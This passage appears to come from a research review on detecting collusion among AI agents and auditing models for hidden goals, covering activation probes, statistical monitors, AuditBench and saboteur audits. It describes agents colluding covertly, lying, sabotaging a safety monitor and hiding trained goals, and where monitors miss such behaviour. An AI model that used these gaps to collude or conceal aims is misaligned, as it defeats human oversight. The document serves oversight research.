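| Peak Suspicion | The highest score in the group |
| Deception Split | The mean of the two highest scores minus the mean of the two lowest |
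| Asymmetry Probe | A trained combination of the scores' variance, range and mean with the Deception Split |
| Sorted Concatenation | A second classifier's verdict on all four agents' activations, arranged in order of their scores |
| Activation Alignment | The average similarity between agents' activations, without using the probe |

HELIOS derives two of these from a standard statistical tool, the generalised likelihood ratio:

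Λ = (highest probability of the scores if some group C colludes) / (highest probability of the scores if nobody colludes)

The numerator uses the best-fitting group out of all permitted groups, with the best-fitting values for the honest agents' average score and the amount by which collusion raises it. The denominator assumes no collusion and uses the best-fitting average. A large Λ means some colluding group explains the scores much better than chance does.

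If the scores are independent and normally distributed with a known standard deviation σ, the ratio becomes simple. For two colluders among four agents, Rose and colleagues prove that ln Λ is the square of the Deception Split divided by 2σ². The same algebra works for other group sizes if the split is replaced with a scan statistic:

S(C) = (mean inside C − mean outside C) / √(1/|C| + 1/|not C|)

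Here |C| is the number of agents in C. An average over fewer agents is noisier, so the bottom line of the formula corrects for this to make groups of different sizes comparable.

Suppose five agents score 3.0, 2.6, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1. The top two average 2.8 and the other three average 0.13, so S = 2.67/0.91 = 2.92 for the top two. S is only 2.01 for the top agent alone and 2.10 for the top three, so the scan selects the top two. With σ = 1, Λ is about 71.

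That is less conclusive than it sounds, because the scan selected the pair based on the scores. A pair chosen in advance would reach 2.92 by chance only 0.17% of the time. But five agents contain 25 subgroups of two, three or four, and the chance that at least one of them reaches 2.92 could be as high as 4.4%. The overseer therefore has to set the threshold from the highest S found in each honest run. The scan also can't detect collusion if all five agents collude and their scores rise together, because there is no agent outside the group to compare them with.

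### Why no single test is best

If the overseer knew exactly which agents might collude and how far their scores would rise, a likelihood-ratio test would catch the most collusion at any given false-alarm rate. Without that knowledge, the best test depends on what the colluders do. For example, the Deception Split is 2 both for a group that scores 4, 0, 0 and 0 and for one that scores 2, 2, 0 and 0, while Peak Suspicion is 4 for the first and 2 for the second. Peak Suspicion is therefore better than the Deception Split at catching a group in which one member stands out, but worse if the signal is spread over two members.

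The same problem arises over time. Suppose collusion raises an agent's score by 0.5 in each of 20 rounds. No single round looks unusual, but the total rises by 10, which is 2.2 times its standard deviation. If the agent colludes in only one round and its score jumps by 5, the total rises by only 1.1 standard deviations, although that round would stand out on its own. An overseer should use the total score in the first case and the highest single score in the second, but won't know beforehand which case applies.

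### Accumulating evidence without more false alarms

Monitoring a group for more rounds should make collusion easier to detect, but it also gives more chances for false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 1% per round and independent errors, 63% of honest groups would trigger at least one within 100 rounds.

HELIOS avoids this by converting each round's result into an e-value, a number whose average is at most 1 when nobody colludes. If p is the share of honest rounds that would look at least as suspicious, the conversion is

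E = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²)

A round that just falls in the most suspicious 1% (p = 0.01) has an e-value of about 4.5, and a typical round (p = 0.5) has one of about 0.64. The overseer multiplies each round's e-value into a running product and raises an alarm if the product ever reaches 100. Three rounds at p = 0.01 bring the product to 88, and a fourth brings it to 392.

The product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays games that give no advantage. The gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, however long the game lasts. Likewise, at most 1% of honest groups will ever trigger the alarm, even if the overseer checks after every round. This limit holds only if later honest rounds resemble those used to calculate p, given what has already happened in the conversation.

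Stopping when the product falls to a low level β does not in general limit the share of missed collusion to β, although Rose and colleagues say it does. If the probe can't detect some kind of collusion, the product will shrink just as it does for honest agents, and the overseer will miss nearly all collusion of that kind. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested this sequential method on NARCBench.

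### What the probes detected

The first version of the study tested one model, Qwen3-32B. The five methods had average AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.86 across the six unfamiliar tasks and blackjack. The revision tested four models with public weights, and the best method for each reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 on blackjack.

| Version and model | Six unfamiliar tasks, worst to best method | Blackjack, worst to best method |
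|---|---|---|
| First version, Qwen3-32B | 0.54–0.84 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Revision, Qwen3-32B | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Revision, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Revision, DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| Revision, GPT-OSS-20B (only three of the six tasks usable) | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

These are good results for a probe trained only on committees, but an operator would have to choose a method before knowing which one would work best. Activation Alignment scored 0.99 on blackjack with GPT-OSS-20B, where the next best method scored 0.77, but it was the worst of the five methods on the unfamiliar tasks with Qwen3-32B. The first version recommends running several kinds of method and investigating if any of them raises an alarm, but the operator would then also have to deal with the false alarms from every method.

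Some of the scores come from very few runs. For Qwen3-32B, Peak Suspicion's AUROC on the software-release task fell from 0.77 in the first version to 0.32 in the revision, while on code review it rose from 0.69 to 1.00. Only four of the six collusive software-release runs were usable in the revision, so comparing them with six honest runs gives only 24 pairs.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, recall was much lower outside blackjack. With Llama-3.1-70B, which had the best results overall, Activation Alignment caught all of the collusion on blackjack, but the best method caught only 38% on the unfamiliar tasks. The false-alarm rate on blackjack is also uncertain because there were only 20 honest sessions. A detector that flags 14% of honest sessions on average would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 20.

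Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With two colluders among eight Qwen agents, Peak Suspicion's AUROC on the unfamiliar tasks was 0.51, compared with 0.84 for two colluders among four. One likely reason is that with more honest agents, there is a greater chance that one of them scores highly by accident. Sorted Concatenation did best, at 0.64, and improved to 0.74 when half the agents were colluding. Every method still scored at least 0.998 on blackjack.

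Detection was generally better in larger models. In the smallest, GPT-OSS-20B, the five methods had average AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.79 across the usable tasks and blackjack, compared with 0.77 to 0.94 in the largest, Llama-3.1-70B. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and these four differ in much more than size. But if more capable models do represent collusion more clearly, probes might become more useful as models improve.

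More complicated probes didn't help. On Qwen3-32B, plain logistic regression averaged 0.81 over the five methods and all the unfamiliar tasks, including blackjack, while a small neural network averaged 0.56. Stopping the logistic regression's training early even improved results slightly. A probe that fits the committee data too closely seems to learn patterns specific to committees more than general signs of collusion.

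### Were the activations needed?

Activations should have the greatest advantage on the blackjack task, since the colluders are trying to sound like everyone else. In the first version, the researchers examined 39 hands in which the partner and the honest players read the same message from the card counter. The partner's average score while reading it was +0.29, compared with −1.41 for the honest players. The partner may have scored higher because it decoded the message, or because its instructions told it to use the code.

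Language models that read the table talk varied in how well they detected collusion. Qwen3-32B flagged one of the 20 collusive sessions and none of the 20 honest ones. Gemma 4 31B flagged all 20 collusive sessions and 19 of the honest ones. Claude Sonnet 5 initially flagged all 40 sessions. When the researchers explained how card counters might cheat, it flagged 19 collusive sessions and nine honest ones. After it also saw examples of blackjack collusion with different codes, it classified all 40 sessions correctly.

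A strong reader could therefore find the collusion in the text if told what to look for. The probe was trained only on committees, so a fairer comparison gives Claude examples of committee collusion instead. Claude then caught 11 of the 20 collusive sessions with no false alarms. This is decent evidence that activations add something when the overseer doesn't know what form the collusion will take, but weaker evidence for the first version's claim that the text of these conversations contains no usable signal.

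### Finding coalitions without examples of collusion

*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (Berg, Schneider and Bailey, 2026) proposes a method that, unlike NARCBench's probe, doesn't need labelled colluders to learn from. It measures the mutual information between each pair of agents' activations, which is how much knowing one agent's activations reduces uncertainty about the other's. It then represents the agents as a network, with stronger links between agents whose activations share more information, and looks for the best way to split the network into two groups.

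The best cut separates agents with weak links while keeping strongly linked agents together. For two sides A and B, it minimizes

cut(A, B)/vol(A) + cut(A, B)/vol(B)

where cut(A, B) is the total strength of the links between the sides, and vol is the sum of each member's links to everyone else. Suppose there are four agents, the links between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4 have strength 0.5, and all other links have strength 0.1. Separating 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 gives 0.4/1.4 + 0.4/1.4 = 0.57. Separating agent 1 from the rest gives 1.33, and pairing 1 with 3 gives 1.71, so the method finds the two natural pairs. Since checking every cut is impractical in a large network, Berg and colleagues use an approximation based on an eigenvector of a matrix built from the links. They can then divide each side again to find smaller coalitions.

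The test used 12 small neural networks that earned rewards for matching the choices of others in their group. The networks formed three groups of four, each containing two pairs. The first cut kept every group intact in four of five training runs, and further cuts recovered all six pairs in every run. When two networks swapped groups halfway through training, their rewards soon returned to normal, but the information links changed to match the new groups.

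In a control experiment, the researchers trained each network separately to copy one of the same three sets of answers. Networks trained on the same set agreed 98.4% of the time, so a method based only on behaviour found three coalitions. The activations showed almost no grouping, which was correct because the networks had never interacted.

However, this worked only because the researchers gave each network different random inputs while measuring its activations. When they gave all the networks the same inputs, the three false coalitions appeared in the activations as well. This also undermines the main experiment, where networks in the same group received the same target as part of their input. The method may have found only which networks received the same input, which happens all the time among real agents in a shared conversation.

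The language-model test is further from real collusion because it used a single model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which read sentences about four people called Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave. The researchers treated the activations at each name as if they came from a separate agent. The method recovered the described teams in all five trials, even though links within teams were only about 9% stronger than links between them. But when the text put Alice and Bob on one team and described Alice working closely with Carol, the method still grouped Alice with Bob. This suggests that official team labels could hide collusion between members of different teams, which an overseer would want to find.

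Even an accurate map of coalitions wouldn't show which ones are harmful. Agents that work together honestly also share a lot of information, so an overseer would still have to compare the map with the working relationships the operator approved.

### Monitoring agents that exchange internal states

Some agents can communicate without writing messages, by passing a vector of activations directly into another agent's input. This reportedly uses 50–80% fewer tokens than exchanging text and runs three to seven times as fast. A monitor that reads the transcript can't see this exchange, only what the receiving agent eventually does.

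Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, designed a monitor for a platform that hosts such agents. The monitor learns only from harmless exchanges and runs three checks in order. It first measures how far the transmitted vector and the receiver's response to it lie from their normal values. It then tests whether the vector pushed the receiver toward a harmful action. Finally, it uses a sparse autoencoder to look for features that are rare or absent in harmless exchanges. An exchange triggers a full alarm only if it crosses all three thresholds.

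The second check compares the receiver's possible actions with and without the suspect vector, much as Denamganaï's replay test does for text. In an auction where low bids are the harm, the score is

S₂ = max(0, mean bid without the vector − mean bid with it) + 5D

where D is the relative entropy between the two sets of bid probabilities. Suppose the receiver can bid $10 or $20. Without the vector it bids $10 in 30% of cases, and with the vector it does so in 80%. The mean bid falls from $17 to $12, D is 0.53 and the score is about 7.7. The entropy term would also pick up a change in bidding that left the mean the same.

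Kaur and colleagues tested the monitor in simulated auctions with four small models. They optimized a vector in advance to encourage the lowest bid, and told the receiver that a private signal was coming and that it should infer the sender's strategy. Compared with independent bidding, this raised the share of lowest bids by 56 to 63 percentage points in three of the models and by 17 points in the fourth, Vicuna-7B.

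When both agents ran on the same model, the full monitor had a mean AUROC of 0.993, while the best single check averaged 0.814. An unusual vector may have no effect on the bid, and a changed bid may have another cause, which may explain why combining the checks worked better. Agents from different model families need a translation between their activations, which the researchers learned from harmless exchanges, and the mean AUROC for these pairs was 0.854. Both of the monitor's averages include cases where the agents colluded openly in text, so neither measures how well it detects hidden vectors alone. The monitor also had a matching run without the suspect vector for comparison, which a live platform would have to generate.

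The platform can intervene as well as raise an alarm. In one experiment, it replaced suspect vectors with harmless ones and recomputed the affected agents' decisions under harmless instructions. Bidding returned exactly to normal, but Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that this was guaranteed because the procedure reproduced the harmless run.

The monitor still had an AUROC of at least 0.917 in auctions with up to 100 bidders. The researchers report that it needed to check at most 0.202% of possible sender–receiver pairs, which is 20 out of 9,900 for 100 bidders. But those 20 are the pairings scheduled between cartel members, whose identities the researchers already knew. A platform that didn't know them would have to check every exchange between bidders or find another way to choose which to check.

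## Whether collusion detectors read the decision or only the instruction

Rose and colleagues kept only the runs in which the agents secretly instructed to collude did so. As a result, every agent in NARCBench's training data that had the instruction colluded, and no other agent did. A probe could therefore score perfectly just by detecting that an agent had received the instruction.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a formula for this overlap in experiments on lying. Suppose half of a model's prompts tell it to deceive and half tell it to be honest. If it lies at a rate of d₁ when told to deceive and d₀ when told to be honest, the label "told to deceive" matches the label "lied" in a share of cases equal to

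½[(1 − d₀) + d₁]

If a model always obeys, the labels for its instruction and its decision always match, so no test on that data can show which one a probe has learned. If the model is told to lie in half the runs, and lies in 60% of those and never otherwise, the labels match in 80% of all runs. The other 20% can show which label the probe has learned, but discarding the disobedient runs removes them.

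As a precaution, Rose and colleagues put the collusion instruction only in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of an agent's context. But a transformer's activations at any token depend on all the earlier text, including the system prompt. They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it found no difference. Neither half had the instruction, though, so this test couldn't show whether the main probe was detecting it.

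### Agents who refuse and agents who choose

Mohsin and Rahman built their benchmark to separate the instruction from the decision. They reused NARCBench's 50 committee scenarios, with Qwen3-14B playing every agent. Groups of three to eight members discussed two options for four rounds and then voted. From a randomly chosen round onward, some members' prompts included extra text. In the collusion episodes, this text was an instruction to secretly steer the group toward the option that the evidence didn't support (the target).

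| Kind of episode | What the selected members receive | Episodes | All selected members voted for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Secret instruction and, for two or more, a private channel | 1,000 | 41% |
| Refusal | The same, plus a note that the agent has decided not to take part | 300 | 4% |
| Honest coordination | An honest reason to confer, and a private channel | 600 | 2% |
| Open preference | A preference for the target that they may state openly | 150 | 1% |
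| Cost pressure | Nothing private; the chair tells everyone that costs favour the target | 150 | – |
| Lone deceiver | Secret instruction to act alone | 300 | 43% |
| Ordinary | Nothing | 700 | – |
| Free choice | Secret instruction, with the decision left to the agent | 900 | – |
| Free choice, honest motive | An honest reason to confer, with the decision left to the agent | 200 | – |

The refusers received the same instruction as the colluders, word for word, and 681 of their 706 private replies were refusals. But the note in their prompts had fixed that decision in advance. In the free-choice episodes, the agents decided for themselves, and 1,802 joined while 560 refused. Joining meant either voting for the target or agreeing to the plan in private, and only 674 agents did both.

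Mohsin and Rahman added most of these comparisons after a first version of the benchmark proved too easy. A probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on it, but scored failed attempts as high as successful ones and flagged every "colluder" that had no partner. They also wrote each instruction in five ways and tested probes only on scenarios and wordings that the probes had not been trained on. In a second task, with 1,476 episodes, a board decided whether to accept a code change with a hidden flaw.

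### Reading the votes

An attempt at collusion succeeds when every colluder votes for the target, so a monitor that scores the episode after the vote can find successful collusion by checking the votes. A rule that flags any episode in which someone voted for the target had an AUROC of 0.990. The same rule can't detect collusion before the vote, when there are no votes to check. Language model judges had an AUROC of 0.97 when they scored episodes after the vote and 0.67 when they scored them before it.

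Mohsin and Rahman therefore score every attempt before the vote, including the 588 that failed. The leak is smaller in code review, where honest boards sometimes accept a flawed change. The voting rule still had an AUROC of 0.98 there, but it caught only 15% of collusion at a 1% false alarm rate.

They say NARCBench's committee scores have the same weakness, but this is less clear. One appendix to the revised NARCBench paper describes averaging activations over the three discussion rounds before the vote, while another describes taking them at the final recommendation. On the unfamiliar tasks, Rose and colleagues used each agent's final response, which can include its vote.

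### Detecting the instruction

Mohsin and Rahman first used NARCBench's method to train a probe on colluders and the honest members of the same committees. The probe could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46) and was little better at distinguishing colluders from honest coordinators (0.60). Before the vote, it caught 6% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate.

They also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from those of ordinary agents. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of ordinary agents. Both methods therefore respond mainly to an unusual instruction, whether or not the agent follows it.

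The researchers then trained a stronger probe, including refusers and the other innocent groups among its honest examples. It caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate and separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But it could have separated them by detecting the refusal note, so the researchers deleted the secret instruction and the private messages from each agent's context and recomputed the activations for the same public messages. The AUROC fell to 0.61.

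Removing the instruction lowered the AUROC less in the other tests, to 0.75 in code review and to 0.77 and 0.80 in committees run on two other models. Mohsin and Rahman had decided in advance to count the finding as replicated only if the AUROC without the instruction was 0.75 or lower. Code review just met this standard, and the two committees just missed it.

The deletion may exaggerate the problem, because the probe had never been given a colluder's message without the instruction and might do badly on any unfamiliar input. Two comparisons avoid this objection by leaving the prompt intact. In episodes where the colluders neither made a private deal nor voted for the target, the probe still raised an alarm 59% of the time, compared with 90% when they acted and 5% for refusers. Among agents with a free choice, those who refused still scored 2.2 standard deviations above a normal message,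 while those who joined scored 4.9 above. So the decision affects the score, but an agent can score high just for having the instruction.

Ordinary agents are also too easy a comparison. A classifier given only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but from refusers with an AUROC of only 0.54.

A probe that detects instructions can still be useful. It recognized the instruction in new wordings much better than a simple word-count classifier, which caught only 49% of attempts even though it had access to the prompts and private messages. An operator who can read every prompt has little need for such a probe, but it can help when an attacker may have inserted an instruction into an agent's input without the operator's knowledge. In that case, even an alarm about an agent that refused is useful, because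 it shows that someone tried to recruit the agent. However, the alarm doesn't distinguish agents that complied from those that refused.

### What the public messages could reveal

The retrained probe did far better than any monitor that read the public discussion. The best of those monitors, a language-model judge, caught 25% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. One reason is that colluders often revealed little in the discussion. In 57% of committee attempts and 52% of code-review attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target before the vote.

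To estimate how much a reader could learn from the arguments alone, Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each message supported. Its labels matched the majority view of three people on 97% of 60 sampled messages. A classifier that used every member's position in every round caught 5% of committee attempts and 36% of code-review attempts. It caught none of the attempts in which colluders never argued for the target. In committees, the probe caught 77% of such attempts.

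The researchers call this the public-record ceiling, but some text monitors exceed it. A word-count classifier caught 20% of committee attempts, four times as many as the best possible reader of the positions alone, and the language-model judge caught five times as many as that reader. Tone and wording evidently contain information that a list of positions leaves out.

The probe's lead is still weak evidence that activations reveal more than text in general. An agent's activations depend on its secret instruction and private messages, so the probe had indirect access to material that the text monitors never saw. Counting every attempt also helps the probe. In about 15% of collusion runs, the colluders never acted on the instruction, and a probe that flags those runs is scored as having detected collusion.

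Most of the attempts with no public argument failed. They made up only 19% of the successful attempts, which implies that they made up roughly 84% of the failed ones. The 57% figure therefore overstates how often text monitors would miss collusion that changes a decision. An operator would still want to know about failed attempts, since the same agents might succeed next time.

### Do lie detectors have the same problem?

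Probes for lying in a single model also tend to learn from examples in which the model was told to lie. Kumar told Gemma 3 models to give false answers, but in 29–41% of cases they answered correctly anyway. In the larger model, the probe's AUROC was 1.000 when the model lied and 0.998 when it told the truth despite the instruction. The smaller model's two scores were just as close. Kumar notes that the probe might be detecting an intention to deceive, or only a particular kind of prompt.

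*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed lies with lies that Llama-3.1-70B told without instruction. The uninstructed lies came from scenarios that gave the model a fact and a reason to hide it. Another language model classified the answers as deceptive or not.

| Training examples | Test examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Instructed lies | 1.000 |
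| Uninstructed lies | Instructed lies | 0.999 |
| Uninstructed lies | Uninstructed lies | 0.981 |
| Instructed lies | Uninstructed lies | 0.918 |

Training on instructed examples therefore helped the probe detect uninstructed lies, though less than training on uninstructed examples did. It helped much less with identifying the type of lie. When a probe was trained on instructed examples to distinguish inventing facts from leaving them out, it correctly classified only 16% of the uninstructed inventions.

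Other evidence is less encouraging. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares a deceptive and a truthful response to the same example, so differences between situations can't help the detector. The detector scored the deceptive response higher 90–100% of the time when a prompt had asked for deception, but only 53–72% when none had.

Luikham's test had no such matching, so the probe might have learned which situations tempt the model to lie, but that probably explains little of its success. A probe trained on uninstructed lies reached only 0.604 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun its answer. It should have done better there if the situations had been enough to predict the lies. The differences between the two studies in training data and kinds of lies may matter more.

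The weak result at the end of the prompt also raises the question of whether the model has made a decision by that point. If two copies of a model receive exactly the same text, they have the same activations until one of them writes a different word. Models usually choose words partly at random, so one copy may lie while the other tells the truth. When this happens, a probe can't find the decision before the model starts writing, because the model hasn't made it yet.

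### Learning from agents' own choices

Mohsin and Rahman applied the same idea to groups by training a "decision probe" on the free-choice agents. The agents who joined and those who refused had the same instruction, so the probe couldn't tell them apart by detecting the instruction.

| Test | Retrained probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice: joiners against refusers (AUROC) | 0.86 | 0.98 |
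| Colluders against scripted refusers (AUROC) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, without the instruction and private messages (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Colluders against honest coordinators, without the instruction and private messages (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Committee attempts caught at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

The result of 0.73 supports only a limited version of the researchers' conclusion that the activations contain the agent's decision. Once they had deleted the instruction and private messages, colluders and refusers had the same kind of context as an honest agent, and the same model weights. The remaining difference in activations therefore had to come from the agents' public messages. A good enough reader of those messages could in principle find the same evidence.

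With the full context, the probe could also detect a private message in which the agent had agreed to the plan, and the researchers had identified joiners partly by such private agreement. Honest coordinators also agree with each other in private, and they caused the probe's worst false alarms. Mohsin and Rahman accept that the probe responds more to private agreement than to a secret intention.

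The decision probe is also too weak to use as a monitor on its own. The basic version caught 19% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Adding honest groups to the training data raised this to 30%, and adding agents who chose freely whether to coordinate for an honest purpose raised it to 45%. The researchers hadn't planned these additions in advance, so the 45% figure may be somewhat too high.

More training examples of joining seem unlikely to help. When the researchers increased them from 160 to 674, recall rose only from 10% to 14%. They suspect that the strength of the signal in a model of this size and the choice of honest examples limit recall.

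Operators who can review slightly more false alarms can catch many more deceptive cases. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 18.9% of cases when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, and 56.8% when it allowed them on 2%. This suggests that many deceptive cases score just below the stricter threshold.

### A goal that no prompt mentions

A better test of whether a probe detects more than instructions is to remove the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one copy of the model on replies by colluders who had acted on their instructions, with those instructions deleted from the context, and another copy on replies by honest coordinators. They then ran both copies and the original model in ten new scenarios, giving every agent the same honest prompt. In a pilot, agents running the copy trained on colluders' replies voted for the target 96% of the time, and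 the other agents never did.

The retrained probe distinguished agents with the implanted goal from the honestly fine-tuned ones with an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe reached 0.928. A word-count classifier trained on the public messages from the same episodes reached 0.807. These episodes contained no secret instruction, so the probes' higher scores can't come from detecting one.

The researchers also looked only at messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public. The retrained probe still scored 0.991 and the decision probe 0.891. When they also excluded everything after the first private argument for the target, the retrained probe scored 0.970. The decision probe fell to 0.668, and its uncertainty range includes chance.

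Neither probe worked well with its old alarm threshold. The retrained probe flagged every run with the implanted goal, but also 21% of runs with the honestly fine-tuned copy and 28% of runs with the original model. The decision probe flagged none of these comparison runs, but it caught only 14% of the runs with the implanted goal. An operator could set a new threshold using runs known to be honest, though that would be harder if every available copy of the model might have the hidden goal.

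The probes may also have detected the colluders' style, since fine-tuning on their replies could leave a trace of it in the activations. Honest fine-tuning doesn't control for this. The implanted goal was also crude. Without a stated motive, the model could learn only to join its partners in pushing the option with less support, and it voted for that option openly. The result is good evidence that a probe trained on instructed colluders can respond to something learned in fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that it would detect a carefully concealed aim.

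### Erasing the probe's direction

To check whether the model itself uses the probe's direction w, Mohsin and Rahman erased it from the colluders' activations while they wrote. With w scaled to length one, this means replacing each activation vector h with

h′ = h − (w·h)w

For example, if h is (5, 0) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then w·h is 3 and h′ is (3.2, −2.4). Because w·h′ is zero, the probe's score for h′ is zero plus any constant term. The part of h perpendicular to w stays the same.

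Collusion then succeeded in 26% of attempts (95% interval 18% to 35%), down from 41%. Erasing a random direction gave a rate of 43%, so the model seems to use this direction when it colludes. The effect is modest, since about three-fifths of the usual successes remained.

Adding the direction to refusers' activations didn't make them collude, even when the researchers added enough to garble the text. They think the direction may represent having a collusive goal that the agent hasn't refused, and that the decision to act on it may be only a small part of the signal. This would explain why the probe flags idle colluders and agents with a fine-tuned goal. Their experiments didn't test this interpretation directly.

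### Collusion that nobody asked for

Emergent collusion is the hardest case for these probes. Both research teams tested their probes on it, using work by Xinrui Shi and colleagues on agents that review each other's output, and got results that seem to conflict.

Rose and colleagues made new runs with Qwen3 in Shi's set-up. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, and they sometimes accepted it even though a character-counting bug prevented them from sending enough of it to check. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds in which at least one agent colluded. A language-model judge found that the agents stated a plan to collude in only two of those.

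Of the NARCBench methods, Sorted Concatenation had an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the three that rely entirely on the probe's scores were at chance, between 0.49 and 0.51. The "partial transfer" that Rose and colleagues report is therefore not evidence that the learned direction itself transfers.

Even the 0.73 needs some caution, because the activations came from a reflection phase that apparently followed the agents' verdicts. If so, information about the verdict could have leaked into the activations, and a method could do well by detecting that an agent had already accepted the work.

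Mohsin and Rahman tested the probe on episodes released by Shi and colleagues, in which the agents discussed their collusion openly. Without retraining, the probe scored at chance (0.50), while a word-count classifier reached 0.89 because the evidence was in the words. The probe's failure is more surprising, since its input is activations from a model that had processed those same words. The probe had learned to recognize secret instructions and covert steering in committees, and agents that collude openly may produce neither pattern.

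Besides using different probes, the two tests differ in whether the agents stated their plans. They almost never did in one test, which left a text monitor little to find, but did so openly in the other, which made the text monitor's task easy. An operator who didn't know which kind of collusion to expect would have reason to use both a text monitor and a probe, though neither test shows a probe that works reliably when agents don't state their plan.

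The silent cases may not have been collusion. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may simply have judged badly when they accepted work they couldn't check. Their count also includes rounds in which only one agent accepted such work, although their definition of collusion requires at least two. A probe trained on these rounds might learn to detect careless reviewing, so researchers would first need a way to distinguish an agent that is doing its partner a favour from one that is reviewing carelessly.

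## Whether auditors can find a hidden goal they were not told about

In the last section, researchers used probes to detect behaviour they had already described. An auditor of a new model usually has no such description and must work out what might be wrong before testing for it. Blind audits measure how well auditors do this. One team trains a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams investigate the model without knowing the goal or how the model learned it.

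### The game that started it

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described a blind audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. The researchers trained their test model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. It also began exploiting flaws it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models rather than just a few habits. The researchers then trained it to conceal this goal.

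Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to trick the model into revealing its goal, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the goal.

One failure is weak evidence that access made the difference, but other results also suggest that it did. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. When Anthropic later had AI agents play the original game, interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. However, this training data was unusually revealing because it included documents written to teach the model about the flaws. If a goal arises by accident, the training data may contain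 no such documents.

### Agents as auditors

Skilled human auditors are scarce, and each can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers can run AI agents on the same game as often as they like, since each run starts fresh. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three such agents.

The first is an investigator with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools. In one run, it used interpretability to guess that its target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the target. It found the hidden goal in the original game in 13% of runs. Its main weakness was fixating on early ideas, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

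Pooling several investigators' reports could in principle do better. If ten investigators each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would find the goal 75% of the time. But the agent that combines their reports has to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones, and copies of one model may all reach the same wrong answer.

The second agent builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher has specified. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't, and most of its failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. The third holds hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for anything worrying. It found seven of ten implanted behaviours, but produced many transcripts that a person had to review. Anthropic warns that the results on the original game may be unrepresentative, because it used that game to develop the investigator.

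A later test shows how much the human reviewer can matter. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless versions for comparison. They generated about 2,100 transcripts with Petri, a tool in which one model stages test conversations and another scores the target's behaviour. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models.

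Petri's summary reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs, although its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage. In one transcript, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor responded by emptying the list of signs of deception that the monitor looked for. But all five models misbehaved in minor ways, and the averages over thousands of transcripts hid the serious cases. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

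The test was easy in one respect because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide. In its reasoning, one saboteur mentioned its "hidden goal" of sabotaging Anthropic.

### How AuditBench varies the difficulty

AuditBench trained its models to hide their behaviours, and taught Llama 3.3 70B each of the 14 behaviours in two ways. In one version, the model learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other, it learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which an AI called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour, and a prompt later told the model that it was PRISM-4.

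Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents on about 51%. The researchers therefore trained every model not to confess, using two methods. The milder one showed the model examples of answers that revealed nothing. The stronger one also penalized confessions, and lowered the two rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of training concealment produced 56 models.

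The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens while chatting with the model it was investigating and using one added tool, then made its ten guesses. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Added tool | What it does | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | The target continues plain text, with no chat format | 58.0% |
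| User sampling, with prompts from a second model | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a second model | The target has to begin its answer with chosen words | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the second model | The investigator writes each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Summaries and transcripts of 50 staged conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a direction for honesty to the target's activations | 22.3% |

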